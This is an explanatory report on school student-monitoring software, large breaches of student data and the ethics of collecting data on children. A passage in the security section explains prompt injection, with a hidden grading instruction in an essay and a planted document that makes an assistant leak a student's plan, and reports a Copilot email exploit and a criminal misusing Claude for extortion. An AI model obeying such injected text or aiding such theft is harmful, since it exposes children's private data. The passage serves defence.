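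Monitoring differs from teaching analytics mainly in its aim. An AI tutor records how long a student spends on 3/4 + 1/6 to choose the next hint. Monitoring software may scan the same work for signs that she is in danger, breaking a rule or threatening someone. A false alarm can bring a police officer to her classroom, which is more serious than the tutor giving her an exercise that is too easy.

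Between June and August 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, along with 1,030 high school students. Eighty-nine percent of teachers and 87 percent of students said their school monitored students' online activity. Only half of parents knew of any monitoring at their child's school, and a quarter said there was none. The Center's *Hidden Harms* (2022) also found that 89 percent of teachers reported monitoring, so adoption seems to have levelled off.

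### How safety software works

The software company Gaggle monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle's product works in Vancouver, Washington.

The monitoring software scans what students write or search for on a school laptop or tablet 24 hours a day, and their activity on a personal device whenever they log in to a school account. A classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort text into categories, looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence. Such classifiers typically score each item and flag those above a set threshold.

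Gaggle's software then sends a screenshot of the flagged item to a human reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, phoning officials if the danger seems imminent. In the rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student. Otherwise the school decides what to do. One Vancouver counselor received three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases.

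*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six had human reviewers. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and two had staff who handled crises themselves and could contact the police at their own discretion. These counts rely on the companies' own descriptions and treat small and large companies equally.

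### Why so many alerts are false

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district's students produce a million documents, messages and searches a month, and that 100 of these show a real danger. The classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous items and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 dangerous items and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the share of flags that are real is

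90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent. If only ten items were dangerous, the share would fall below 1 percent, although the classifier would be just as accurate.

Human review helps a good deal. If reviewers discard nine in ten false alarms but also, by mistake, one in ten real ones, the school receives 81 real alerts and 100 false ones. It misses 19 of the 100 dangerous items, ten because the classifier didn't flag them and nine because reviewers discarded them. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous items but also send reviewers more harmless homework and jokes.

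The Associated Press obtained records of student monitoring from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the monitoring software, Gaggle, sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the alerts came from homework. Officials also called in students from a photography class because the software had flagged their pictures for nudity. It had already deleted the photos from the students' Google accounts, but some students had backup copies that showed the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the software's settings.

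Lurye notes that companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so Lawrence may not be typical. Its figures also can't show how many students in danger the software missed.

In Vancouver, nearly 2,200 students, about 10 percent of enrolment, triggered at least one alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, about one in four students did, perhaps because they do more creative writing. A sophomore had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told Bryan and Lurye she was glad the school was being safe but that it could be "a bit much".

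### Whether alerts prevent suicide or violence

Supporters argue that a student who is thinking about suicide may reveal it in an online search before telling any adult, and that schools should not ignore warnings they could see. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, compares unmonitored children online to children on a playground without fences or supervisors. He points out that a school may be liable if someone makes a threat on its computers. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In the Seattle-area Highline district, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim deliberately typed messages for staff to find, according to the former superintendent. A Vancouver counselor said that even a false alarm can be useful because it lets her meet a student she might not otherwise have met.

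Monitoring probably did get some of the students help they would not have got otherwise, but there is very little evidence that it reduces suicide or violence. Bryan and Lurye report that RAND researchers in 2023 found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and that no independent research shows a measurable fall in student suicides or violence. O'Daffer and Bloss also found a "dearth of research on efficacy" in 2025.

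The number of alerts does not show whether monitoring software prevents suicides, because most young people who write about suicide do not die by it. A school that intervenes after an alert can rarely know what would have happened if it had not. A single district's figures are also too small to show an effect. At an assumed rate of 5 suicides per 100,000 students a year, a district of Vancouver's size, with about 22,000 students, would expect about one death a year, which is too few to detect even a halving of the risk.

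Gaggle's 6 million students would be enough to show whether the software substantially reduces deaths. At the same assumed rate, about 300 of them would die each year. Chance would usually move that number by 20 or so, so a fall of a fifth, or 60 deaths, would stand out. Researchers could compare districts that adopted the software at different times, while allowing for some districts buying it after a death. The data for such a study already exist, so the lack of evidence after years of use is hard to excuse.

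Any benefit also depends on how adults respond to alerts. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about $5 per student a year and roughly the cost of one extra counselor. That is cheap if the alerts reach people with time to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counselors.

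Gaggle sent close to 1,000 alerts to the school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, in 2023-24, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. A nonbinary student at the high school died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The district failed to act properly on reports it already had, though one death doesn't show that monitoring fails in general.

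### Privacy and self-expression

Monitoring companies collect students' most private writing and store it together. When reporters asked Vancouver for records of what Gaggle had flagged, the district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak, and some files contained role-play with AI chatbots. The screenshots had no password, so anyone with a link could read them. The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff who receive an alert at night can respond quickly.

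At least six of the students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Another student had confided in a teacher who promised to keep an assignment confidential, without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. Most staff had found the software helpful, but in 2023 the board voted to stop using it.

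Students who know about the software may also stop looking for help. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, told Bryan and Lurye that she no longer searched for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counselor has noticed that students find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. This harms the students who censor themselves and makes the software less likely to catch those in danger.

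Patterson replies that students who want open free expression should not look for it on school computers. That is reasonable advice for a teenager with her own phone and laptop, but some students only have a school computer. Zoe's father asked whether she could bring her own laptop to school, and the district refused.

### Who faces the most monitoring

Students who rely on school equipment face more monitoring because the software stays on the device at home. In the 2025 survey, 90 percent of teachers whose schools monitored students said the monitoring covered school-issued devices, 29 percent said it covered personal devices, and 39 percent said it continued outside school hours. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reports that students of color and students from lower-income communities are more likely to depend on school devices at home. Richer students therefore have more privacy even when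 a school applies the same monitoring rule to every laptop it issues.

The software may also flag some groups of students more often than others. According to Hurkadli and Stewart, monitoring tools frequently treat LGBTQ resources as sexually explicit or inappropriate. They also cite research finding that schools disproportionately monitor students with disabilities, and that schools with mostly Black and brown students are more likely to use surveillance technology. O'Daffer and Bloss suggest that biased algorithms may put marginalised students at higher risk of being flagged, but they studied websites, not alerts. Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured false-alarm rates by race or disability.

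An alert about an ambiguous message may also have worse consequences for Black and Latino students, whom schools already discipline at higher rates. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that 66 percent of parents, and 78 percent of Black parents, were concerned about schools sharing their children's data with law enforcement.

### Police and immigration officers

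In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl within hours of a message she sent to friends in a chat linked to her school email, which Gaggle's software had flagged. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Her parents say in a lawsuit that they could not speak to her until the next day and that officers strip-searched her. According to Lurye, a court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

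Patterson told Lurye that the school had not used Gaggle as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law leaves schools little room to treat an alert as a joke, whatever the software's maker intended.

Alerts can also lead to forced medical care. In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. That is about one hospitalisation for every seven alerts. Supporters can argue that the district found these children in time. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group, says that a very high number of children who go through involuntary examinations remember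 them as traumatic. The figures don't show how many of the 72 needed to be in hospital.

FERPA does little to stop this. It lets schools disclose education records without consent in a health or safety emergency, to comply with a court order or subpoena, and in some cases to juvenile justice officials. Monitoring adds to the records that officials can ask for. Before schools used this software, the school would have had no record of the girl's joke unless a friend reported it.

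Monitoring and data sharing can expose some families to immigration enforcement. In the 2025 survey, 17 percent of teachers said their school or district had shared information such as grades, attendance or discipline with immigration officers in the last school year, the same share as the year before. Thirteen percent said a staff member had reported someone in the school community to immigration officials without being asked. Teachers may be mistaken about what their district does, and several could be describing the same event, so these figures do not show what share of schools was involved. Hurkadli and Stewart describe several recorded cases in which immigration officers contacted students after monitoring software had flagged them. They also cite an investigation that found police using school security footage to help immigration enforcement, sometimes without the district's knowledge.

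### The Lawrence lawsuit

No federal law directly determines how closely a school may monitor a student's account, so US students have challenged monitoring under the Constitution. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, arguing that its monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists. According to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, the district had agreed to exempt journalists from the monitoring software to protect their confidential material, but the students allege that it never did.

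The claim that monitoring is an unconstitutional search is difficult for both sides. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed schools to search students without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and monitoring software scans everyone without such grounds. But in 1995 the Court allowed random drug tests of school athletes, and a district can argue that students expect little privacy on accounts it owns.

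Gaggle's contract in Lawrence ended in summer 2025, and the superintendent told the court that the district "has stopped using Gaggle to monitor students", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. The district had switched to ManagedMethods, a similar product, without a school board vote. The newspaper's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) reports that the district tried to charge student journalists almost $13,000 for records about the change. Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith and in July 2026 ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs. Her order concerned the state's open records law and did not decide whether the monitoring is lawful. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

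### Minnesota's device law

The Minnesota Legislature (2022) barred government bodies, including public schools, and their technology providers from electronically accessing or monitoring certain features of school-issued devices. The ban covers location tracking, cameras and microphones, and students' interactions with the device, such as typing and web browsing.

The exceptions are broad, and Bluffview Montessori's *Student Data Privacy Act*, a Minnesota school's summary of the law, lists most of them. A school or provider may monitor a device if it has a warrant, if the device is missing, or if it needs to respond to an imminent threat to life or safety. It may also do so with advance notice for teaching, technical support or supervising exams, and where federal or state law or a funding program requires it. If it monitors a device because of a threat, it must tell the student or a parent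 within 72 hours what it accessed. If giving notice would be dangerous, the 72 hours start when the threat ends.

The emergency exception does not fit software like Gaggle's well, because the software must read everything to find a threat. A district that wants to keep scanning could instead rely on the exceptions for federal law and funding programs. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that receive certain federal discounts on internet service to have a safety policy that includes monitoring children's online activity. But the Act states that it does not require schools to track the internet use of any identifiable person. A teacher who walks around the room and looks at screens could arguably satisfy the monitoring requirement, so this case for constant scanning is weak.

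### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Its drafters doubted that software can read emotions reliably, since people express them differently across cultures and situations, and worried about the imbalance of power between an institution and the people in it. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

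The ban would stop a school from using webcam software that rates pupils as bored or anxious. However, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. Software that guesses a pupil's mood from the words in an essay is outside the ban, although the GDPR still applies to it. The guidelines also allow a school to track pupils' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software does not infer emotions.

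A European version of Gaggle that scanned only text would therefore not break this ban. The safety exception would do little to justify using cameras, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health. A school could not justify rating every pupil's mood all day by saying that a few might be depressed.

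## Security: how student data are stolen and what is lost

A breach is any unauthorised access to personal data, or any unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction of them. It can be accidental, as when Vancouver released students' documents to reporters.

### Theft, extortion, insiders and accidents

Outsiders steal data by getting into a system and copying files. In May 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for sending large files, before anyone had warned its users, and copied about 19,000 files from New York City's schools. According to the New York City Department of Education's *Data Security Incidents*, staff fixed the software within hours of hearing about the flaw, but the criminals had taken the files four days earlier.

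In an extortion attack, criminals threaten to publish stolen data or leave the victim's computers locked unless they are paid. Bellflower Unified, a district in Los Angeles County, lost many of its network services in August 2025. In October, a group called Rhysida claimed responsibility and demanded 10 bitcoin, then worth about $1.15 million. Comparitech, a security research site, could not verify the group's claim. The district began writing to victims in June 2026, ten months after the attack, according to Comparitech's *Los Angeles school district warns students of data breach*.

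Insider misuse means that someone with access, or with a colleague's password, looks at or changes records without a good reason. In schools this person is often a student. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 99 breaches of student data reported between 2016 and 2020. Students caused 27 of the 52 intentional breaches, most often to change grades, and school staff caused 21 of the 25 accidental ones.

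Simple accidents can expose student data. A California online school included families' personal information in the public agenda packets for its board meetings. It noticed the mistake in November 2025 and wrote to families in March 2026 (California Online Public Schools' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026)). New York City restricted the sharing settings on its electronic files after a 2021 leak affected about 3,000 students, according to Chalkbeat's *Data leak affects about 3,000 NYC students and 100 employees, officials confirm*.

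Students and careless staff probably cause a large share of school breaches, but these breaches usually affect a single class, school or district. The breaches that affect millions of children happen at vendors.

### Why schools are targets

Although schools have little money, criminals target them partly because a few companies hold the records of thousands of districts. The law firm Reed Smith explains that most institutions that use a dominant platform did not choose its security settings and cannot audit them, so a single failure at one vendor can expose students in dozens of countries. A criminal who breaks into the vendor can also threaten all of its customers at once.

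Schools and their vendors keep records for a long time, partly because former students need transcripts and states need statistics. Few people protect these records. In a 2023 survey by CoSN, the association of school technology leaders, about two-thirds of districts had no full-time cybersecurity employee.

No federal agency collects complete reports of school breaches, so national figures are poor. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps public bodies defend their networks, published the best recent count in March 2025. Between July 2023 and December 2024, 82 percent of the K-12 organisations reporting to the center experienced the effects of a cyber threat, and the center confirmed about 9,300 incidents. "Effects" is a broad term, so the figure does not mean that 82 percent lost student data. The GAO found in 2022 that schools typically lost between three days and three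 weeks of learning after a cyberattack, and that recovery took two to nine months.

### Why a child's record is hard to repair

A bank can replace a stolen card number in a few days, but a child's birth date is permanent, and the US government rarely changes a Social Security number. Adults can look for fraud in their credit reports, but most children have no credit history to check, so a thief who borrows money in a child's name may go unnoticed for years (IntelFusions, *Hackers stole data on millions of California students*, 2026). US parents can freeze the credit file of a child under 16 for free, which stops most lenders from opening an account in the child's name, but few parents seem likely to do this before something goes wrong.

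A credit freeze does nothing about the loss of privacy, which can be worse. In 2023 Minneapolis's school district refused to pay a $1 million ransom, and the criminals published hundreds of thousands of its files, including accounts of sexual assaults, suicide attempts and abuse at home. Neither the students in those files nor an identity-protection service can make them private again.

### Three large breaches

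| | PowerSchool | Canvas | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Keeps districts' official student records | Handles assignments, grades and messages | Runs California's state tests |
| When | 19 to 28 December 2024 | 25 to 30 April 2026, and again on 7 May | 22 May to 18 September 2026 |
| Way in | Stolen login to a support portal | Flaw linked to free teacher accounts | Stolen login to a file-transfer site |
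| Most sensitive data | Some Social Security numbers and medical notes | Private messages | Disability, homelessness, country of origin |
| People affected | About 50 to 72 million, depending on the count | Unconfirmed; the hackers claimed 275 million | Every public school student since 2023, and some who left as early as 2006 |
| Ransom | Paid | Reportedly paid | None reported |

### PowerSchool

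PowerSchool's student information systems hold the official records of many US and Canadian districts. In December 2024 a hacker used a contractor's stolen login to enter the company's support portal for districts. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, and one of its maintenance tools could export data from the districts' databases. The hacker copied names, addresses, birth dates and parents' contact details, and for some students also grades, medical notes or Social Security numbers. PowerSchool discovered the theft on 28 December, told districts on 7 January 2025 and later offered two years of free identity protection.

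Reports of how many people were affected vary widely. In his ransom demand, the hacker claimed to have records on 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, or about 72 million people, from 6,505 districts. Federal prosecutors later used similar numbers. Bloomberg Government's *KKR, Instructure Sued After Canvas EdTech Tool Data Breach* gives nearly 50 million students and teachers in 4,700 districts. Both counts average about 11,000 people per district, so they probably differ mainly in which districts they include. The often-repeated figure of 62 million leaves out teachers, who are included in the 50 million.

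Either way, the total is so high that a large share of the records must belong to former students. US public schools enrol about 49 million students, and many of them attend districts that never used PowerSchool. Toronto's school board found that the stolen data on its students went back to 1985, so some of the people affected were in their forties or fifties.

PowerSchool paid a ransom, and the hacker sent a video that appeared to show him deleting the data. But in May 2025 someone used a surviving copy to demand money from individual districts, including Toronto's and several in North Carolina. PowerSchool said this was not a new breach, since the samples matched the data stolen in December.

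That month, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student, over the hack and a ransom demand of about $2.85 million in bitcoin. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. It is unclear who sent the later demands to districts, so the data may still be at risk despite his conviction.

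### Canvas

Canvas is a website where teachers post assignments, record grades and exchange messages with students. It is made by Instructure, which also counts the tools US districts use. According to the Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice* (2026), intruders extracted data between 25 and 30 April 2026, and Instructure discovered the intruders on 29 April. By 2 May the company was describing the incident as contained.

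The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and threatened to publish the data unless Instructure paid. On 7 May it broke in again and replaced the Canvas login page at many schools and universities with a ransom message, in the middle of final exams. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about cybercrime, reported that day that Instructure had taken Canvas offline and put up a notice about "scheduled maintenance". Canvas was working again by the next morning. Instructure had traced both intrusions to a problem with Free-for-Teacher accounts, which individual teachers could open without a school contract, and had shut those accounts down.

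Teachers' free accounts had already caused trouble over consent, but here they exposed the records of institutions that did have contracts.

According to Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs*, the intruders took data including names, email addresses, student ID numbers, course enrolments and messages between users. The company found no evidence that they had taken passwords, birth dates, government identifiers or financial information. The messages are the most worrying loss because a student may have used one to tell a teacher about a bereavement or an illness, and Reed Smith notes that people wrote them expecting privacy.

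The figure of 275 million users comes from ShinyHunters, which had good reason to exaggerate. It is about nine times Reed Smith's figure of more than 30 million active Canvas users. Former students could explain much of the gap, and some people have separate school and college accounts. The hackers' list of victims is easier to check. Trend Micro's *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach* counted 8,809 institutions on it in 50 countries. Fewer than one in five (1,616) were K-12 districts, although a district can contain many schools. Instructure did not confirm the 275 million in its May statements, but the Center for Internet Security's *Free Security Resources K-12 Districts Need Post Canvas* (2026) repeated it two months later without attributing it to the hackers.

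On 11 May, a day before the hackers' deadline, Instructure announced an "agreement" with them. It said the hackers had returned the data, supplied logs showing that they had destroyed their copies, and would not extort its customers. Instructure has not disclosed whether it paid them or how much, but The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation* and Reed Smith both treat the agreement as a payment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) puts the original demand at roughly $10 million.

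In a letter the next day, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) told Instructure's chief executive that violations of FERPA had "likely occurred" and that it was concerned about the ransom. It argued that payment does not guarantee the return of the data and encourages further attacks. Instructure could reply that its customers faced publication within a day and that refusing would not have protected them either. The PowerSchool case supports the department on the first point, since PowerSchool also paid and received proof of deletion. There is little evidence on whether Canvas customers came to harm. Scroxton (2026) reported that the breach hit 160 British universities and that the damage appeared limited, but universities are not schools, and stolen messages can surface years later.

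### ETS

Educational Testing Service (ETS) is a nonprofit that runs California's standardised tests under a contract with the state education department. From 22 May to 18 September 2026, an intruder copied student files from a site ETS used for large file transfers. *ETS Breach Exposes Millions of California Students’ Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) traces the breach to a compromised ETS login. ETS discovered the breach on 25 September, about four months after the copying began. It disabled the account, then took the site offline and built a new one.

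The stolen files describe children in more detail than the Canvas data do. Greig (2026), in *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach*, reports that they include names, home addresses, birth dates, race, primary language and country of origin. They also show a student's main type of disability, the help she gets on tests, her scores, and whether she qualifies for programs for homeless or migrant children. They contain no Social Security numbers or information about parents, so they would be less useful to a thief for opening a bank account than the PowerSchool data. But for a family that fears immigration officers, a list that combines a child's country of origin with her home address may be more dangerous than a stolen Social Security number.

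The breach covers everyone enrolled in California's public schools since 2023, which is probably closer to 7 million students than the 5.7 million reported in many headlines. The headline figure is enrolment in a single year, and about one student in fourteen is new to the system each year. The intruder did not get every item for every student.

It also covers students who left a California school as far back as 2006 without the state receiving confirmation that they had enrolled elsewhere. Someone who left at 16 in 2006 is now about 36. The state had recorded these people as possible dropouts or unexplained departures. Many of them may have had the least contact with schools since, and their old addresses will make them hard to notify.

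California began notifying families on 16 October. ETS is paying for two years of identity protection. Families must apply by 19 March 2027, according to *Data breach exposes California student information* (Dale, 2026). A seven-year-old's protection will end when she is nine, but she normally can't take out a loan until she is 18. The state is reviewing whether ETS met the security terms of its contract. As of 20 October, no group had claimed the attack, and ETS had found no sign that anyone had published the data. The education department said that ETS had taken steps to reduce the risk of publication, but a spokesperson declined to tell Greig what they were.

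### Accounts, suppliers and old data

In all three cases, the attacker reached students' records through a company rather than a school, so the schools could not have stopped the intrusion by being more careful with their own computers. Doug Levin, director of the K12 Security Information Exchange (K12 SIX), a nonprofit that helps schools prevent cyberattacks, saw similarities between the Canvas and PowerSchool attacks (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools*).

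Accounts were the weak point in all three attacks. Two attackers used stolen logins, and the third exploited accounts that the company gave away for free. Earlier, an intruder broke into Illuminate Education, another school software company, with the login of an employee who had left more than three years before (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Canvas Gets Schooled*).

Old records increased the damage. Data minimisation directly affects the size of a breach. If Toronto had moved records of students from the 1980s to offline storage, the PowerSchool hacker could not have copied them through a support portal. Districts have reasons to keep some old data, since a 50-year-old may need proof that she graduated, but she is unlikely to need her childhood medical notes.

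### What AI changes

These systems were databases of student records, not AI tools. They were the kind of central store that parents feared when they campaigned against inBloom in 2013. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of hackers stealing student data from an AI product built for schools.

That is only weak evidence that these products are secure. Most are a few years old and hold fewer records than PowerSchool, so they have been less attractive targets. A vendor may also fail to notice an intrusion, as ETS did for four months. The closest school case is Ed, a chatbot that the Los Angeles school district launched in 2024. A former employee of its maker, AllHere, alleged that the company sent students' personal information to other companies that did not need it. Nobody established that outsiders had taken the data. AllHere collapsed within months of the launch.

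Other AI services have already exposed users' conversations. In January 2025, security researchers found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. A year later, researchers reported that Bondu, which makes an AI toy, had left about 50,000 conversations with children open to anyone with a Google account. Both companies secured the data after the researchers told them.

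AI tools give thieves more to steal. Stolen chat logs from an AI tutor would include everything children had typed, such as the mention of dyslexia in the fractions example. Memory files could be worse, because they gather scattered remarks into a short summary of the person. Language models also make a large leak easier to use. Someone looking for one child in the hundreds of thousands of Minneapolis files once had to search by hand, but an AI model can now read the files and list every mention of her.

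AI tutors bring in more suppliers, and a breach at any company that processes data for a tutor may expose the tutor's users. In November 2025 hackers stole the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. They did not get any chats.

The risk adds up quickly. Suppose that a student's data sit with 48 companies, the number of tools that the average student uses, and that each has an invented 1 percent chance of a breach in a year. The chance that at least one of them has a breach is

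1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38

or 38 percent a year. Many of the 48 tools hold almost nothing about her, so the real figure for serious breaches is much lower. The calculation also shows why consolidation is not a simple answer. A district that moved everything to one vendor would cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, but a breach there would expose everything.

**Prompt injection.** A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A student might hide a line in an essay asking an automated grader for full marks, which is cheating but not a breach. Prompt injection becomes a security problem when the tool can also read other people's data. If a teacher's AI assistant has access to her email and class files, a hidden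 instruction in one shared document could cause it to copy a student's support plan into a message to a stranger.

In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An email could make the assistant reveal internal data even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Preventing such attacks in general is harder. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against these attacks and similar tricks, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

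Limiting what the tool can do is more dependable. A leak of this kind requires private data, text from an untrusted person and a way to send information out, so removing any one of these prevents it. A tutor that can see only one child's conversation and cannot send messages has little to leak. An assistant connected to a whole school's mail and files has all three. Schools take on more risk by connecting an AI tool to their other systems than by using a chatbot on its own.

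ShinyHunters often gets in by phoning employees and pretending to be technical support, according to Krebs on Security. AI reduces the work such deception takes. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, 54 percent of recipients clicked on a link in personalised emails that an AI system wrote and sent by itself, compared with 12 percent for ordinary junk email. Emails written by human experts did no better than the AI's. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write a tailored ransom demand for each. Since then, models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

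Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before criminals do, or to notice that an account is suddenly copying millions of files. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations found that those using AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained a breach 80 days faster. However, IBM sells such tools, and the organisations that bought them may already have had better security teams. Small districts would struggle to use these tools themselves, since someone has to respond to the warnings, but a large vendor that uses AI to protect its own systems would help all the districts it serves.

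The US Department of Education's letter to Instructure suggests that officials now see AI as part of security. The department asked for the company's documents on the risks of adopting AI, along with security audits and lists of who had access to what.

### Defences and the evidence for them

Multi-factor login has the best evidence. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key, so a stolen password is not enough. A 2023 Microsoft study of its own business customers estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of losing control of an account by about 99 percent, and by 98.6 percent even when the password had leaked. Microsoft has an interest in the result, but the effect is very large and the mechanism is simple.

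Multi-factor login would probably have stopped the PowerSchool hacker. The ETS case is less clear, because file-transfer accounts often belong to programs that run overnight, with nobody there to enter a code. A company can protect these accounts by accepting logins only from known computers and limiting how much each account can download. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the office of the Education Department that runs student aid, presents Canvas as another reason for multi-factor login on every school account, including students'. This is generally good advice, but a district that had followed it would still have lost its Canvas data, because the flaw was in Instructure's product. Multi-factor login is also hard to use with young children who don't have phones.

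Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails is popular but seems to help much less than multi-factor login. Researchers followed about 19,500 employees of a California university health system through eight months of simulated attacks. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Hospital staff may differ from teachers, but a district with money for only one measure should probably choose multi-factor login.

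Districts can also check their vendors. Federal Student Aid advises them to confirm that connected companies meet security requirements and have no unnecessary access to student data. It also recommends removing unused accounts and free accounts that teachers opened themselves. Removing accounts is easier because a district can count them itself, while it can seldom inspect a vendor's servers. Vendors' promises are a poor substitute for inspection. In 2023 PowerSchool and Instructure were among the first six education companies to sign a federal pledge to build stronger security into their products, and hackers got into both within three years.

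Money limits how well schools can protect student data. When the Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million for cybersecurity in a three-year trial, they applied for $3.7 billion. The trial should eventually show which purchases helped, which little research on schools has measured. For now, districts rely heavily on free resources and on groups such as K12 SIX. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Canvas Cyber Incident* explains that K12 SIX's public guidance is only a small part of its work and that the rest is for members. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, who coordinated state leaders' response to the Canvas breach, said the lack of federal capacity made him feel like "one person holding together a sector".

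Deleting data needs no new technology, and it works whatever the attacker's method, since nobody can steal a record that no longer exists. But someone has to decide what to delete, and a vendor or agency rarely suffers for keeping too much until a breach occurs. A testing company needs to know about a student's disability to give her extra time in an exam. Once the results are final and the period for appeals has passed, the company seems to have no reason to keep that information.

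## Ethical arguments about collecting data on children

Some critics would object to collecting student data even if no vendor ever lost a record or broke a promise, and their reasons differ enough to need separate answers. In 2019 the political scientist Priscilla Regan and her co-author Jolene Jesse listed six ethical concerns about personalised learning: information privacy, anonymity, surveillance, autonomy, discrimination and ownership of information. They argued that grouping all six under "privacy" makes them too easy to dismiss. For example, a vendor can encrypt its database and still run software that steers a child towards easier courses.

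### Contextual integrity

The dominant academic theory of privacy is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Settings such as medicine, friendship and school each have norms about who may share what with whom. On her view, sharing information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its setting, and otherwise respects it. A doctor may send a patient's symptoms to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum does not equate privacy with secrecy, or even with data minimisation, because she sees nothing wrong with information that flows appropriately.

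*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

Suppose the girl from the fractions example types to her AI tutor one evening that she can't concentrate because her father has lost his job and her parents shout at each other every night. She could have told a teacher the same thing after class.

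| | Told to a teacher | Typed to an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The girl and her parents | The girl and her parents |
| Sender | The girl | The girl |
| Type of information | Trouble at home | Trouble at home, plus the time, her account and perhaps an inferred mood |
| Recipient | One teacher | The vendor, its cloud host and its model supplier, and perhaps a teacher or monitoring company |
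| Transmission principle | The teacher keeps it private unless the girl needs help or the law requires a report | Contracts that the girl has never seen |

The recipients and the transmission principle have changed, so Nissenbaum would presume a violation of privacy, as she would if a priest repeated a confession. She judges whether a new practice is justified by comparing it with the old one, asking whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as autonomy, and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that a doctor will repeat what they say may lie or stay away, so confidentiality serves health as well as the patient's feelings. Similarly, a child who expects others to see her remarks may stop telling the tutor what confuses her.

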